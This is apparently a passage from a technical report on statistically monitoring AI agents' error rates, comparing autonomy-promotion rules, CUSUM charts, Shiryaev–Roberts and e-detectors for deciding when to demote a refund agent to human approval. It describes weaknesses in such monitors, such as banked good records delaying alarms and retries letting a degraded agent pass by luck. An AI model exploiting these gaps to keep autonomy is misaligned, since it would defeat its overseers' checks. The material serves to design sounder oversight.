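The rules vary widely in how much evidence they require. *Earned Autonomy* describes a customer-support agent, built for a hackathon, that needs a 90% pass rate over at least eight samples before staff can approve its proposals with one click. Full autonomy requires 95% over at least 12 samples. An AI judge gives each conversation three scores, and each score counts as a sample, so 12 samples come from only four conversations. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft internet specification, allows an agent to be recommended for more authority after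 20 sessions if its scores are high enough. Even if all 20 sessions had to be flawless, an agent that errs in 6% of sessions would pass 29% of the time.

Two other schemes require more tasks but tolerate some errors. By default, Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder* lets an agent act without human approval after 50 executions if its recent accuracy is at least 92%. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a scheme for agents that release software, in which the top step requires a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no policy violations.

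Applying these rules to the refund agent shows how well each would distinguish between error rates of 2% and 6%. The calculations use the minimum number of tasks, assume correct verdicts and leave out any extra conditions.

| Rule | Healthy agent passes | Degraded agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Four conversations without a failure | 92% | 78% |
| Ten correct in a row | 82% | 54% |
| 92% correct over 50 tasks | nearly 100% | 82% |
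| 95% correct over 100 tasks | 98% | 44% |
| 49 correct in a row, one attempt | 37% | 5% |
| SPRT with 5% limits | at least 95% | about 5% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the schemes that accept 92% or 95% accuracy, since their designers may be content with a 6% error rate. Their numbers don't suit an organization that wants a lower rate. The two shortest rules are harder to defend, because they would pass many agents that are far worse. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of 25.9%.

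Taneja and Weber, who also wrote *The Digital Apprentice*, replace the flat requirement of ten clean runs with the exact form of the rule of three. An operator who tolerates a 10% failure rate needs 29 clean runs, one who tolerates 5% needs 59, and one who tolerates 2% needs 149. For the refund agent's 6%, the formula gives 49. On a single attempt, this rule protects the shop as well as Wald's test does, but it fails most healthy agents because one error fails the attempt. Wald's test takes longer, 71 runs for an agent that makes no errors, but it lets an agent make up for errors.

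Their earlier framework, *The Digital Apprentice*, requires a demoted skill to pass the original promotion test again. One condition is that people corrected the skill less often in the latest window than three windows before. An agent that has fully recovered and errs on a steady 2% of tasks is no longer improving, so with windows of 50 tasks it would meet this condition only about 35% of the time.

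### What the shop should count

The test should start from zero and count only refunds the agent handles after the repair. The errors that set off the alarm came from the old version of the agent. If the alarm was false, they are also a biased sample, because the shop demoted the agent in response to a bad run.

Here too, the shop should grade the agent's original proposals. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a reviewer approves every database query only after correcting it, so the approval rate is 100% even though every query was wrong. Taneja and Weber acknowledge a similar weakness in their ledger, which counts only runs that a person has passed. The ledger measures the failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review.

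Clearing an agent divides the odds that it is degraded by about 19, so its chance of being healthy depends on the odds before the test and isn't always 95%, even if the test is run well. If engineers found a plausible fault and the shop gives the repair an even chance of having worked, a cleared agent has a 5% chance of still being degraded. If nobody found a cause and the shop is 90% sure that the agent is still degraded, that chance is 32% after clearing. Reducing it to 5% would require dividing the odds by 171 instead of 19, which takes 124 correct refunds in a row.

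### Trying again after a refusal

An agent that fails will usually get another chance, so a rule that restarts the count after each error gives a degraded agent repeated opportunities to pass by luck. If the shop requires 49 correct refunds in a row and lets the agent keep trying, a degraded agent is certain to pass eventually, after about 330 refunds on average, even though the formula put its chance at 5% for a single attempt.

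Resets also increase the number of human approvals needed for promotion. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a failure rate of exactly the tolerated 2% would need 965 approvals on average to complete the required 149 consecutive clean runs.

*Many Steps into One* shares one error budget among all the attempts. Its certification test restarts whenever the system learns that the correct answers have changed, and the j-th test may use only 6/(π²j²) of the total budget. These shares add up to one over an unlimited series of tests, so the total budget is never exceeded. If the shop applied the scheme to retests with a total budget of 5% for clearing a degraded agent, the first test would get 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%. An agent that made no errors would need 83, 116 and 136 correct refunds to pass them. The rising requirement seems reasonable, since each failed repair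 is a reason to doubt the next one. It also discourages the shop from rerunning the test without repairing anything.

### Why the test makes a poor monitor

Once the shop clears the agent, the test ends, so it won't detect a new decline the following week. The shop could try to solve this by removing the lower boundary and letting the total run until it reaches +2.94. A healthy agent would then have at most a one-in-19 chance of ever setting off the alarm, even if the shop monitored it for years.

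A good record creates a problem by driving the total far below zero. If the agent settles 500 refunds without an error, the total falls to 500 × −0.0417, or −20.8. If the agent then degrades and makes six errors in every 100 refunds, the total rises by about 2.7 a day.

| Refunds since the shift | Errors since the shift | Total carried over from 500 clean refunds | Total started at zero when the shift occurs |
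|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | −18.2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 12 | −15.5 | alarm at about 110 refunds |
| 500 | 30 | −7.5 | – |
| 800 | 48 | 0.6 | – |
| 900 | 54 | alarm at about 890 refunds | – |

The old record delays the alarm by almost eight days. During that time the agent makes about 47 errors, which only offset the evidence from the 500 clean refunds.

A healthy agent would almost never complete 500 refunds without an error, but ordinary work also delays the alarm. At a 2% error rate, the total falls by 1.9 a day, so each day of normal work adds about 0.7 days to the delay. If the agent degraded after a month of normal work, the alarm would come about 22 days later.

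The arithmetic is correct, but Wald's test assumes that the agent's error rate has been constant since the first refund. If so, 500 clean refunds are strong evidence against a 6% rate. If the rate can change, they show only that it was low during those refunds, not that it is still low.

A lifetime average hides a decline for the same reason, so Agent Control Plane bases demotion on the last 50 verdicts. Sato tries to stop agents from "banking" past performance by letting their scores decay toward a neutral value. But the decay applies only while an agent is inactive, and each new result restarts the inactivity timer, so it wouldn't limit the credit of a refund agent that works every day.

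Restarting the test limits the credit an agent can build up. The shop keeps both boundaries and resets the total to zero each time it reaches −2.94. The agent can then never have more than 2.94 of credit, which a degraded agent uses up in about 110 refunds on average. The drawback is that false alarms recur. Each test of a healthy agent lasts about 140 refunds and has a 5% chance of ending in an alarm, so by Wald's approximation a false alarm occurs about every 2,800 refunds, or 28 days.

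A lower boundary of −2.94 made sense when reaching it meant restoring the agent's autonomy. For an agent that is already autonomous, reaching the boundary only restarts the test, so the shop can move it closer to zero so that less credit can build up. With the boundary at zero, the test becomes a CUSUM chart, which restarts whenever the total would turn negative and so builds up no credit. *Many Steps into One* likewise uses a sequential test to certify a stored routine and a separate CUSUM to withdraw it.

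## The CUSUM chart for errors task by task

A CUSUM chart keeps a single running total, S. The shop starts it at zero and updates it after every refund:

new S = max(0, old S + w).

The score w is the same log-likelihood ratio as in Wald's test, +1.10 for an error and −0.042 for a correct refund. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. Taking the maximum with zero restarts the test whenever the total would turn negative. If the shop adjusts for difficulty, w varies from refund to refund but the rule stays the same.

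The table follows part of one day's work with h = 4. Refunds that it doesn't list as errors were correct.

| Refund | Result | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | correct | 0 |
| 10 | error | 1.10 |
| 11–36 | correct | falls to 0.02 |
| 37–59 | correct | 0 |
| 60 | error | 1.10 |
| 66 | error | 1.99 |
| 78 | error | 2.63 |
| 83 | error | 3.56 |
| 93 | error | 4.28: alarm |

The 27 correct refunds after the error at refund 10 cancel it, so it has no effect on the alarm. From refund 60 onwards, there are too few correct refunds between errors to cancel them. The day's six errors would not have set off the daily p-chart, which has a limit of seven, but a CUSUM threshold as low as 4 also gives more false alarms than the p-chart.

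Staff can keep this total by hand, because it only needs updating when an error occurs. They take the total after the previous error, subtract 0.042 for each correct refund since then, replace the result with zero if it is negative, and add 1.10 for the new error.

### Every window length at once

The agent could have degraded at any past refund, so the shop could add up the scores from each possible starting point to the present and keep the largest sum. This gives the same recursion, and Wang and Xie (2022) derive CUSUM this way in *Sequential change-point detection*. Every sum gains the same score when a new refund arrives, so the largest one stays the largest and the shop needn't store the old data. The floor at zero represents the possibility that the agent hasn't degraded yet.

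The alarm therefore goes off exactly when some stretch of refunds, of whatever length, has scores that add up to h. With h = 4, that means any of the following:

- four errors within 13 refunds
- five within 40
- six within 68
- seven within 95

Each additional error lengthens the stretch by about 27 refunds. A rolling window has one length and one limit, so its designer must guess how fast errors will come. CUSUM checks every length at once, and the likelihood ratio sets the limit for each.

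### How long until an alarm

Starting from zero, the total either falls back to zero or reaches h. If we call each such trip a cycle, the average wait for an alarm is the average length of a cycle divided by the chance that a cycle ends in an alarm. Wald's identity supplies both quantities if we pretend that the total always lands exactly on a boundary. The results are

ARL0 ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.0189

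detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^(−h)) / 0.0267.

The denominators are the average fall in the total per refund while the agent is healthy and the information per task. With h = 4, the formulas give an ARL0 of about 2,600 refunds and a delay of about 113. With h = 5, they give about 7,500 and 150. Raising h from 4 to 5 almost triples the number of refunds between false alarms and adds 37 refunds of delay, because ARL0 grows exponentially with the threshold while the delay grows only linearly.

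Both formulas leave out overshoot, the amount by which the total exceeds h when the alarm goes off. Only an error can set off the alarm, and it usually takes the total past h, as in the table, where the total ended at 4.28. A healthy agent needs a less likely run of errors to go past h than to just reach it, so the formulas understate ARL0. They also understate the delay, but by much less.

An exact calculation is possible if one error offsets a whole number of correct refunds. *A CUSUM Chart for Monitoring a Proportion When Inspecting Continuously* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 1999) showed how to arrange this by changing the degraded rate very slightly. For the refund agent, designing for 6.1% instead of 6% makes one error offset exactly 26 correct refunds. The shop can then add 26 for each error and subtract 1 for each correct refund, never letting the total fall below zero.

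Suppose the alarm goes off at 135 steps. The total can then take only the values 0 to 134, and from each value it can move to only two places. Let L(s) be the average number of refunds until an alarm when the total is s. For a healthy agent,

L(s) = 1 + 0.98 × L(s − 1) + 0.02 × L(s + 26).

L is zero for totals of 135 or more, and a correct refund at zero leaves the total at zero. This gives 135 linear equations in 135 unknowns, which a computer solves immediately. The total is a Markov chain because it moves between a fixed set of states with fixed probabilities. Mousavi and Reynolds set out the same calculation in matrix form in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. The exact ARL0 for this chart is about 24,400 refunds. Replacing 0.98 and 0.02 with 0.94 and 0.06 gives the delay, about 194 refunds.

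Reynolds and Stoumbos also provide a shortcut, a corrected diffusion approximation, which raises h to allow for overshoot and then applies the two simple formulas. When errors are rare, the increase is about a third of the gap between the two scores. For the refund agent, that is 0.37 for ARL0 and slightly less for the delay. With h = 4, the corrected ARL0 is about 3,900 refunds and the corrected delay is about 125.

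The correction is accurate enough for design work. In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues calculated the properties of a chart with 320 states, built to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%. Its exact ARL0 is 29,249 items, compared with about 29,200 from the corrected formula and about 21,300 from the uncorrected one.

### Against the daily chart

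A fair comparison gives both charts the same rate of false alarms. The daily p-chart with a limit of seven errors has an ARL0 of about 24,600 refunds, and CUSUM matches this with a threshold of about 5.8. The table shows the average number of refunds until each chart detects a shift, starting from a clean record. The CUSUM figures use the corrected approximation.

| Chart | Rate rises to 4% | Rises to 6% | Rises to 10% |
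|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, checked at closing time | 940 | 254 | 113 |
| Daily limit, alarm at the seventh error | 922 | 231 | 77 |
| CUSUM designed for 6% | 580 | 190 | 78 |
| CUSUM designed for 4% | 515 | 210 | 95 |

If the error rate rises to 6%, CUSUM raises the alarm 64 refunds sooner than a daily check at closing time, after about four fewer errors. The gain is much larger for small, lasting shifts, which the daily chart handles worst. If the rate rises to 4%, a CUSUM chart designed for that rate raises the alarm 425 refunds sooner, after 17 fewer errors. If the rate jumps to 10%, CUSUM has no advantage over a daily limit that triggers at the seventh error.

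Mousavi and Reynolds found the same pattern in a process with a 1% baseline and slightly correlated observations. When the two charts had about the same false alarm rate, CUSUM detected a rise to 2.5% after 473 observations on average, while a p-chart on batches of 100 took 848, even though it could signal before a batch was complete. For a rise to 10%, CUSUM took 58 observations and the p-chart took 57.

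The table also shows that a poor guess at the degraded rate delays detection fairly little. A chart designed for 6% takes about 13% longer to detect a 4% rate than a chart designed for 4%, which in turn takes about 10% longer to detect a 6% rate. Both charts still detect either rate sooner than the daily limit does.

### A head start

These delays assume that the total is at zero when the shift happens. If a shop restarts the chart after a repair and has particular reason to suspect that the agent is still degraded, it can start the total partway to the alarm threshold, which statisticians call a head start.

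With the threshold at 5.8, starting the total at half that value cuts the average delay in detecting an agent that is already degraded from 190 refunds to about 120. The average wait for a false alarm falls only from 24,600 to about 23,900, because a healthy agent's total usually drifts back to zero, after which the head start has no effect. Saccucci and colleagues recommend a head start of half the threshold and report that DuPont almost always used one in the largest known application of CUSUM, with more than 100,000 charts a day.

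A chart that tracks the gaps between errors, measured in tasks, is mathematically equivalent to a task-by-task CUSUM, yet some researchers concluded that it was more sensitive. Saccucci and colleagues traced the apparent advantage to a head start worth almost one error, which the gap chart has even when its total starts at zero.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

CUSUM has an optimality theorem comparable to Wald and Wolfowitz's for the sequential test, but "optimal" needs a definition when nobody knows the date of the shift. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging a monitor by its worst-case average delay, where delay is the number of refunds from the shift to the alarm. The worst case is the largest average across every combination of a refund at which the shift might happen and a record the agent might have built up before it.

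A CUSUM chart is slowest to detect a shift when its total is at zero as the shift begins, because the total can't go below zero and a higher total can only bring the alarm closer. The 190 refunds in the table are therefore the worst-case delay. The typical delay is somewhat shorter, because a healthy refund agent's total is at zero only about 47% of the time.

Lorden proved that as ARL0 grows, no monitor's worst-case delay can grow more slowly than ln(ARL0) divided by the information per task, and that CUSUM achieves this rate. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that no monitor with an ARL0 at least as long as a given CUSUM chart's has a shorter worst-case delay than that chart. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes this as moving from asymptotic to exact optimality.

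Moustakides' exact theorem is more useful to the shop than Lorden's limit, which describes how delay grows but is a poor estimate of the delay itself. For an ARL0 of 24,600, Lorden's limit gives 378 refunds, twice the true figure. Moustakides' theorem implies that no other analysis of the same error stream could bring the worst-case delay below about 190 refunds without more frequent false alarms. To do better, the shop would need better data, such as a more informative score for each refund.

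Both results assume that the shop knows the two error rates, that refunds are independent and that the shift is permanent. They also depend on the worst-case criterion, so a shop that cares about the average case might prefer a different monitor.

### Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev–Roberts

Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian approach, from the early 1960s, starts with a probability for the date of the shift. Suppose each refund has a small chance r of being the one at which the agent degrades. If the odds that it has already degraded are O, then before the next result arrives they become

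(O + r) / (1 − r).

An error multiplies these odds by 3, and a correct refund multiplies them by 0.96. The shop demotes the agent when the odds pass a chosen level. If r is right, this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability that the alarm comes before the shift.

A constant r reduces the calculation to one number. *On the Wiener Disorder Problem* (2010), which studies a continuous-time version, calls the equivalent assumption reasonable for highly reliable systems. The assumption is less convincing for an agent whose declines tend to follow software updates, although the shop could raise r on the days it installs one. The larger problem is that a shop with a new agent has almost no basis for choosing r.

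The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure removes r. Dividing the odds by r and letting r shrink towards zero leaves

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio.

CUSUM has almost the same form as Shiryaev–Roberts if we write it in ratios instead of logarithms. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) sets out the only difference, which is that CUSUM has max(1, old R) where Shiryaev–Roberts has 1 + old R. CUSUM therefore uses only the starting point for the decline with the strongest evidence, instead of adding up the evidence for all possible starting points as Shiryaev–Roberts does.

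This rule also limits the credit an agent can build up through good work, because R settles at about 23.5 during a long run of correct refunds. The threshold is easy to interpret. While the agent is healthy, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so R grows by an average of one per refund. Setting the alarm at R = 10,000 therefore gives an ARL0 of at least 10,000 refunds.

Wang and Xie note that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal under a criterion that combines the delays for all possible shift dates instead of taking the worst. That criterion suits a team that expects several false alarms and restarts before a real decline. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (2012) concludes that Shiryaev–Roberts is better for detecting intrusions. For demotion decisions, the choice between Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM matters much less than the scores that go into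 them, and CUSUM is easier to update by hand.

### Trust counters as mistuned CUSUMs

Many agent systems already keep a running score that goes up with successes and down with failures. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou and colleagues studied such scores for agent memories, the stored solutions that an agent reuses instead of reasoning step by step. Reuse saves computation, but a stored answer becomes wrong when the underlying facts change. A person or a program then has to notice this and retire the memory.

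Existing systems generally do this by counting votes. In ExpeL, a new entry starts with two points, gains one for each vote in favour, loses one for each vote against and is deleted at zero. ACE counts how often each entry has helped and harmed, and its released code flags an entry once it has harmed at least as often as it has helped. Other systems cap the score to limit how much trust an entry can build up.

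A capped counter has the same form as Page's recursion, because its distance below the cap rises with each failure, falls with each success and can't go below zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that every such counter is the exact CUSUM for one particular shift, which depends on the counter's weights. If a failure and a success count equally and a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, that shift is a rise from 5% to 95%. For the refund agent, equal weights would make it a rise from 2% to 98%.

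How badly this works depends on whether the score, measured this way, tends to rise or fall after the real shift. Suppose the refund agent's counter gives an error k times the weight of a correct refund. At a 6% error rate, there are 15.7 correct refunds for every error, so there are three cases:

- If k is above 15.7, the score climbs steadily after the shift. The delay grows with the logarithm of ARL0, as it does for a well-designed CUSUM.
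- If k is exactly 15.7, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall and reaches the threshold only by wandering. The delay grows with the square of the logarithm.
- If k is below 15.7, the score tends to fall even though the agent has degraded. An alarm requires an unusual cluster of errors, much like a false alarm, and the delay grows as a power of ARL0.

The upper limit is k = 49, above which a healthy agent's score would also climb. The likelihood ratio gives k = 26, which is between the two limits.

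Zhou and colleagues illustrate the power law with a memory whose failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. The ideal weight for a failure is ln(0.25/0.05) / ln(0.95/0.75), or about seven times the weight of a success. With a weight of seven, the average delay is 41 uses when false retirements come about every 160,000 uses, and 54 when they come about every 3 million. With equal weights and similar rates of false retirement, the average delays are 232 and 716 uses, and the delay is proportional to ARL0 raised to the power 0.373.

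The power is higher for the refund agent (0.707) because 6% is much further from 50% than 25% is. Their exact formula for equal-weight counters gives the following waits, measured in refunds. The last column gives the delay for a CUSUM with the same ARL0.

| Counter's limit | ARL0 | Counter's delay at 6% | CUSUM's delay at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,550 | 294 | 110 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 4,700 | 250 |
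| 4 | 6.1 million | 73,000 | 400 |
| 5 | 300 million | 1.1 million | 540 |

The last row shows the circuit breaker in Microsoft's draft specification. An operator who finds the counter too sensitive at a limit of two will naturally try three, the next available setting, but detection is then 16 times slower.

Counters without a cap can be even worse, because past successes accumulate and offset later failures, as they did in Wald's test without restarts. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if a memory's failure rate rises to 25%, an ACE-style rule has at least a 50% chance of never flagging it, and an ExpeL-style rule has at least an 89% chance of never deleting it. For a refund agent with a 6% error rate, the same formulas give 88% and 99.6%.

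### How many stale answers the counters let through

The experiments used multi-step questions about a database of facts, which the researchers edited during the test. Each run had 200,000 questions, and a random 10% of answers were checked against the database. The agents ran on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers applied the ExpeL and ACE retention rules to their own agents' memories, with one vote per checked answer, so they did not test the original ExpeL and ACE systems.

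The counters let through 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the researchers' own method, which also received no notice of the edits. With the model Qwen3-8B, for example, the two counters gave 967 and 946 stale answers per 10,000 questions, and the researchers' method gave 72. On programming tasks, the counters let through 35 to 73 times as many.

Part of this difference comes from the stricter test that a memory must pass before the new method uses it. To isolate the effect of detection, the researchers took 156 cases in which a trusted memory had gone stale and ran each retirement rule on the same checked answers. At the end of the run, the ExpeL-style counter still had 50% of these memories in use, the ACE-style counter had 47%, and a CUSUM with likelihood-ratio weights had 2%. With delays capped at 10,000 uses, the counters took about 4,000 uses on average to retire a stale memory,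 and the CUSUM took 67.

These results are strong evidence against uncapped counters but weaker evidence about the power law. Most edits made a memory almost useless, with average failure rates of 75% to 90%. In that range even equal weights make the score climb, and a capped counter with equal weights needed only about four to six times as many uses as the CUSUM. On 217 real cases of partial staleness, which are closer to the refund agent's situation, the best fixed weight was five to seven, roughly as the theory predicts, but equal weights needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses.

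Slow retirement didn't always make the agent less accurate overall. On a historical timeline of Wikidata facts, where each year's changes affected only a few percent of a memory's answers, the counters left far more stale memories in use than the stricter method did, but the agents' accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher. Using a slightly stale memory was often still better than working the answer out again.

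### From memories to agents

The theorem about weights applies directly to demotion because it covers any series of independent pass-or-fail results with one lasting change, whether they come from a stored answer or a refund agent. A company that demotes an agent by counting errors and successes equally is using a CUSUM designed for the wrong shift, and its own error rates determine the delays in the table above.

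The measured ratios apply to agent demotion only by analogy. A database edit can make a stored answer wrong overnight, whereas a degraded refund agent still gets 94% of refunds right. The experiments also had an exact check for every audited answer, which few organizations have. Retiring a stored answer means solving the problem again, while demoting an agent means paying people to approve its work. None of the experiments measured how many bad actions an agent takes because a counter demoted it too late.

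Zhou and colleagues show that when a shop knows only a range for the degraded rate, designing the chart for the lowest rate in that range gives the best worst-case delay if false alarms are rare. A shop whose software already keeps a capped counter may not need a new monitor. If the software allows different weights, the shop can turn the counter into the chart with an ARL0 of 24,400 refunds and a delay of 194 by adding 26 for an error, subtracting 1 for a correct refund and raising the alarm at 135.

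## Monitoring when error rates are unknown or errors are linked

The calculations of a CUSUM chart's false-alarm rate and detection delay assume that the healthy agent errs on exactly 2% of refunds, that each refund is independent of the others, and that any rise in the error rate is a single sudden jump. A baseline error rate estimated from a trial is rarely exact, and independence is often doubtful for agents. If a payment tool breaks, every refund fails until someone restarts it. A customer who gets a wrong answer may repeat the request and get the same wrong answer. An agent that stores a mistaken solution in its memory may reuse it for weeks.

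### Three errors from one cause

Suppose the healthy refund agent still has a 2% error rate, but its errors always come three in a row because a failed tool takes three refunds to recover. An incident then happens once per 150 refunds on average. On the chart that adds 26 for an error, subtracts 1 for a correct refund and raises the alarm at 135, one incident lifts the total from 0 to 78. A second incident sets off the alarm if at most 21 correct refunds come between them, and the chance of that is about 14%. If the second comes a little later, the total stays high and a third can set off the alarm.

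The exact ARL0 is about 990 refunds, compared with 24,400 for independent errors. The shop would demote a healthy agent every ten days instead of every eight months, although the error rate is the same.

Weaker links between errors also matter. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated ARL0 for a process with a 1% error rate in which each result is correlated with the one before. They compared a CUSUM designed to detect an error rate of 2.5% with a p-chart on batches of 100 results.

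| Correlation between successive results | Chance that an error follows an error | ARL0, CUSUM | ARL0, p-chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 29,249 | 29,135 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 18,465 | 16,957 |
| 0.20 | 21% | 6,988 | 6,000 |
| 0.50 | 51% | 2,271 | 1,925 |

The shop can check its trial data for such links. If 60 errors in 3,000 refunds were independent, only about one should come immediately before another error, so finding six would be strong evidence of a link. Linked errors also make the baseline error rate less certain. If the 60 errors came from 20 incidents, the estimated rate is only about as precise as one based on 20 independent errors.

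A gradual decline in performance leaves ARL0 unchanged but lengthens the delay before an alarm. Suppose the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 6% over 30 days. The CUSUM total tends to fall for the first 12 days, while the rate is below 3.65%. If errors then arrived exactly at their average rate, the total would reach a threshold of 5.8 about nine days later. By then the agent would have made about 30 extra errors, compared with about eight after a sudden jump to 6%. Random variation usually triggers the alarm somewhat earlier.

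### Group the errors, model the link or lengthen the unit

The simplest way to handle clustered errors is to enter only one error per incident. In the example, a healthy agent then has an incident in about 0.7% of entries and a degraded one in about 2.1%. Redesigning the CUSUM for these rates can restore its ARL0 to 24,400 refunds, but by the corrected approximation its delay is about 450 refunds instead of 194. Most of this added delay is unavoidable because linked errors provide less evidence than independent ones.

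Grouping can also hide a decline. If a model update makes the agent misread every discount, all the new errors have the same cause, and a shop that groups them with no time limit will record only one error. The shop should therefore write its grouping rule in advance and include a time limit. For example, it could count errors from the same tool fault or the same customer once per day, so that a fault lasting all week counts seven times.

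Mousavi and Reynolds instead build the link into the scores. In their model, the chance of an error depends on whether the previous task was an error, so there are four scores instead of two. For the refund agent with a correlation of 0.20, they would be:

- an error after a correct refund: +1.10
- an error after another error: +0.14
- a correct refund after a correct one: −0.033
- a correct refund after an error: −0.042

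Three errors in a row now add 1.37 to the total instead of 3.30. In the 1% process with a correlation of 0.20, this chart detected a rise to 2.5% after 510 observations on average. An ordinary CUSUM, with its threshold raised to give about the same ARL0, took 626, and a p-chart took 1,352. With a correlation of only 0.05, the four scores cut the delay from 473 to 448, which hardly justifies the extra work. The model links only neighbouring tasks, so it would miss a bad memory that the agent uses once a day, and it assumes that a decline leaves the correlation unchanged.

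The third remedy is to lengthen the unit. The shop could mark each batch of ten refunds as failed if it contains any error. A cluster of three errors then usually counts once, although one in five such clusters will straddle two batches and count twice. Longer batches split fewer clusters, but they merge separate incidents and delay the decision.

### A bet against the 2% error rate

Newer methods replace the exact 2% rate with the weaker claim that the next refund has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, whatever has happened so far. The rate can vary below that limit for any reason. To test the claim, we imagine someone who bets against it.

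If the chance of an error is 2%, a fair $1 bet on "error" pays back $50. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and always stakes 2/49 of their current wealth, about 4.1%. After a correct refund, they have $0.96 left. After an error, they have that $0.96 plus a payout of $2.04, or $3.00. These multipliers equal the likelihood ratios for a 6% error rate against a 2% rate, which are 0.94/0.98 for a correct refund and 0.06/0.02 for an error, so a likelihood ratio is the multiplier from one particular way of betting.

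If the true chance of an error is p, the average wealth after one bet is

1 + (2/49) × (p/0.02 − 1).

This is at most $1 whenever p is at most 2%. The bound holds at every refund, given everything that came before, so the bettor can't expect to profit by choosing when to stop. Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. By Ville's inequality (1939), if p is at most 2%, the chance of ever turning $1 into $1/α is at most α. So if a bettor turns $1 into $100, either the claim is false or something has happened that had at most a 1% chance.

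A single bet that starts on the first day is a poor monitor because a long good record delays the alarm, as it does in Wald's test without restarts.

### A new dollar for every refund

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every task. The bettor receives a fresh dollar before each refund and lets it ride from then on. An e-detector is a running statistic built from all these bets, such as their total wealth:

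new M = (old M + 1) × multiplier.

With the multipliers 3 and 0.96, this is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. What is new is that the guarantee requires neither independent refunds nor a constant error rate. While the claim holds, no dollar grows on average, so the average total wealth M at the moment of the alarm can't exceed the average number of dollars put in, which is one per refund. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, the average number of refunds before a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α.

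The table applies this to the day of refunds that illustrated the CUSUM chart, with M starting at zero.

| Refund | Result | Dollars put in | Total wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | correct | 9 | $7 |
| 10 | error | 10 | $25 |
| 59 | correct | 59 | $24 |
| 60 | error | 60 | $74 |
| 66 | error | 66 | $197 |
| 78 | error | 78 | $402 |
| 83 | error | 83 | $1,035 |
| 93 | error | 93 | $2,159 |

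To guarantee an ARL0 of 24,600 refunds, a shop would wait for $24,600, which takes three more errors in quick succession. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5.8 has the same ARL0 if the errors are independent, and it would need two more.

The bettor could also use the largest single bet instead of the total, which gives CUSUM in ratio form. The same guarantee applies, because the largest bet can't exceed the total. But the guarantee is then very conservative, as the approximate figures below for the refund agent show.

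| Monitor | Guaranteed ARL0 | ARL0 for independent errors at 2% | Delay at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 5.8 | none if the assumptions fail | 24,600 | 190 |
| Sum of bets, alarm at $24,600 | 24,600 | 35,000 | 230 |
| Largest bet, alarm at $24,600 | 24,600 | 1.9 million | 350 |

With the sum, the guarantee delays detection by about 40 refunds, less than half a day's work. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when nobody can calculate a tighter threshold.

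They also ran a simulation in which the rate of 1s rose from 50% to 60% and the target ARL0 was 500. A CUSUM that was given both rates had the smallest worst-case delay, about 91 observations. A classical method that re-estimates the new rate from the data took up to 124. The sum of bets needed only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, yet it often matched the CUSUM. It was faster than the CUSUM when the change came late, because more dollars were already being bet by then.

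### Paying for what the shop doesn't know

A stake of 4.1% suits a degraded rate of 6%. If the shop doesn't know how bad a decline will be, it can split each dollar among bets suited to 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The 6% bet then receives only a quarter of each dollar, which adds at most ln(4)/0.0267, or about 52 refunds, to the delay.

Detection takes longer when the baseline error rate is uncertain. After a trial with 60 errors in 3,000 refunds, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, so a cautious shop would bet against the claim that the rate is at most 2.6%. Each error then multiplies the wealth by 2.3 instead of 3, so the detection delay for the same guarantee rises from about 230 refunds to about 330.

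Shin and colleagues don't assume independence, but clusters remain a problem. One of their examples monitors the wins and losses of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. It tests the claim that the chance of winning the next game, given all earlier results, is at most 49%, though it may vary below that limit with injuries and form. The monitor, with a guaranteed ARL0 of 1,000 games, raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

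The refund agent with three errors in a row breaks the equivalent rule. After the first error of an incident, the next refund is certain to be wrong, but the bettor still gets 50-to-1 odds. The bettor then profits even though the agent has not gotten worse, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The shop can repair this by betting on whole days. Shin and colleagues also cover results that can take any value between 0 and 1, and the share of wrong refunds in a day is such a result. If X is that share, a day's bet multiplies the wealth by

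1 + λ × (X/0.02 − 1),

where λ is the fraction staked. Links between refunds on the same day no longer matter, provided that each day's expected share is at most 2% given the days before. An incident that runs past midnight still causes a small breach. With λ = 0.9 and an alarm at $244, false alarms come at least 244 days apart on average. The delay at 6% is five or six days if the errors are independent, more than twice as long as with a bet on every refund, and somewhat longer if they come in threes.

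### Comparing two uncertain error rates

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a test that treats both the old and the current error rates as estimates. The test calculates an upper limit for the old rate from a labelled sample and a lower limit for the current rate from incoming results. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower limit is a confidence sequence, so it remains valid however often someone checks it. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most a chosen δ, such as 5%.

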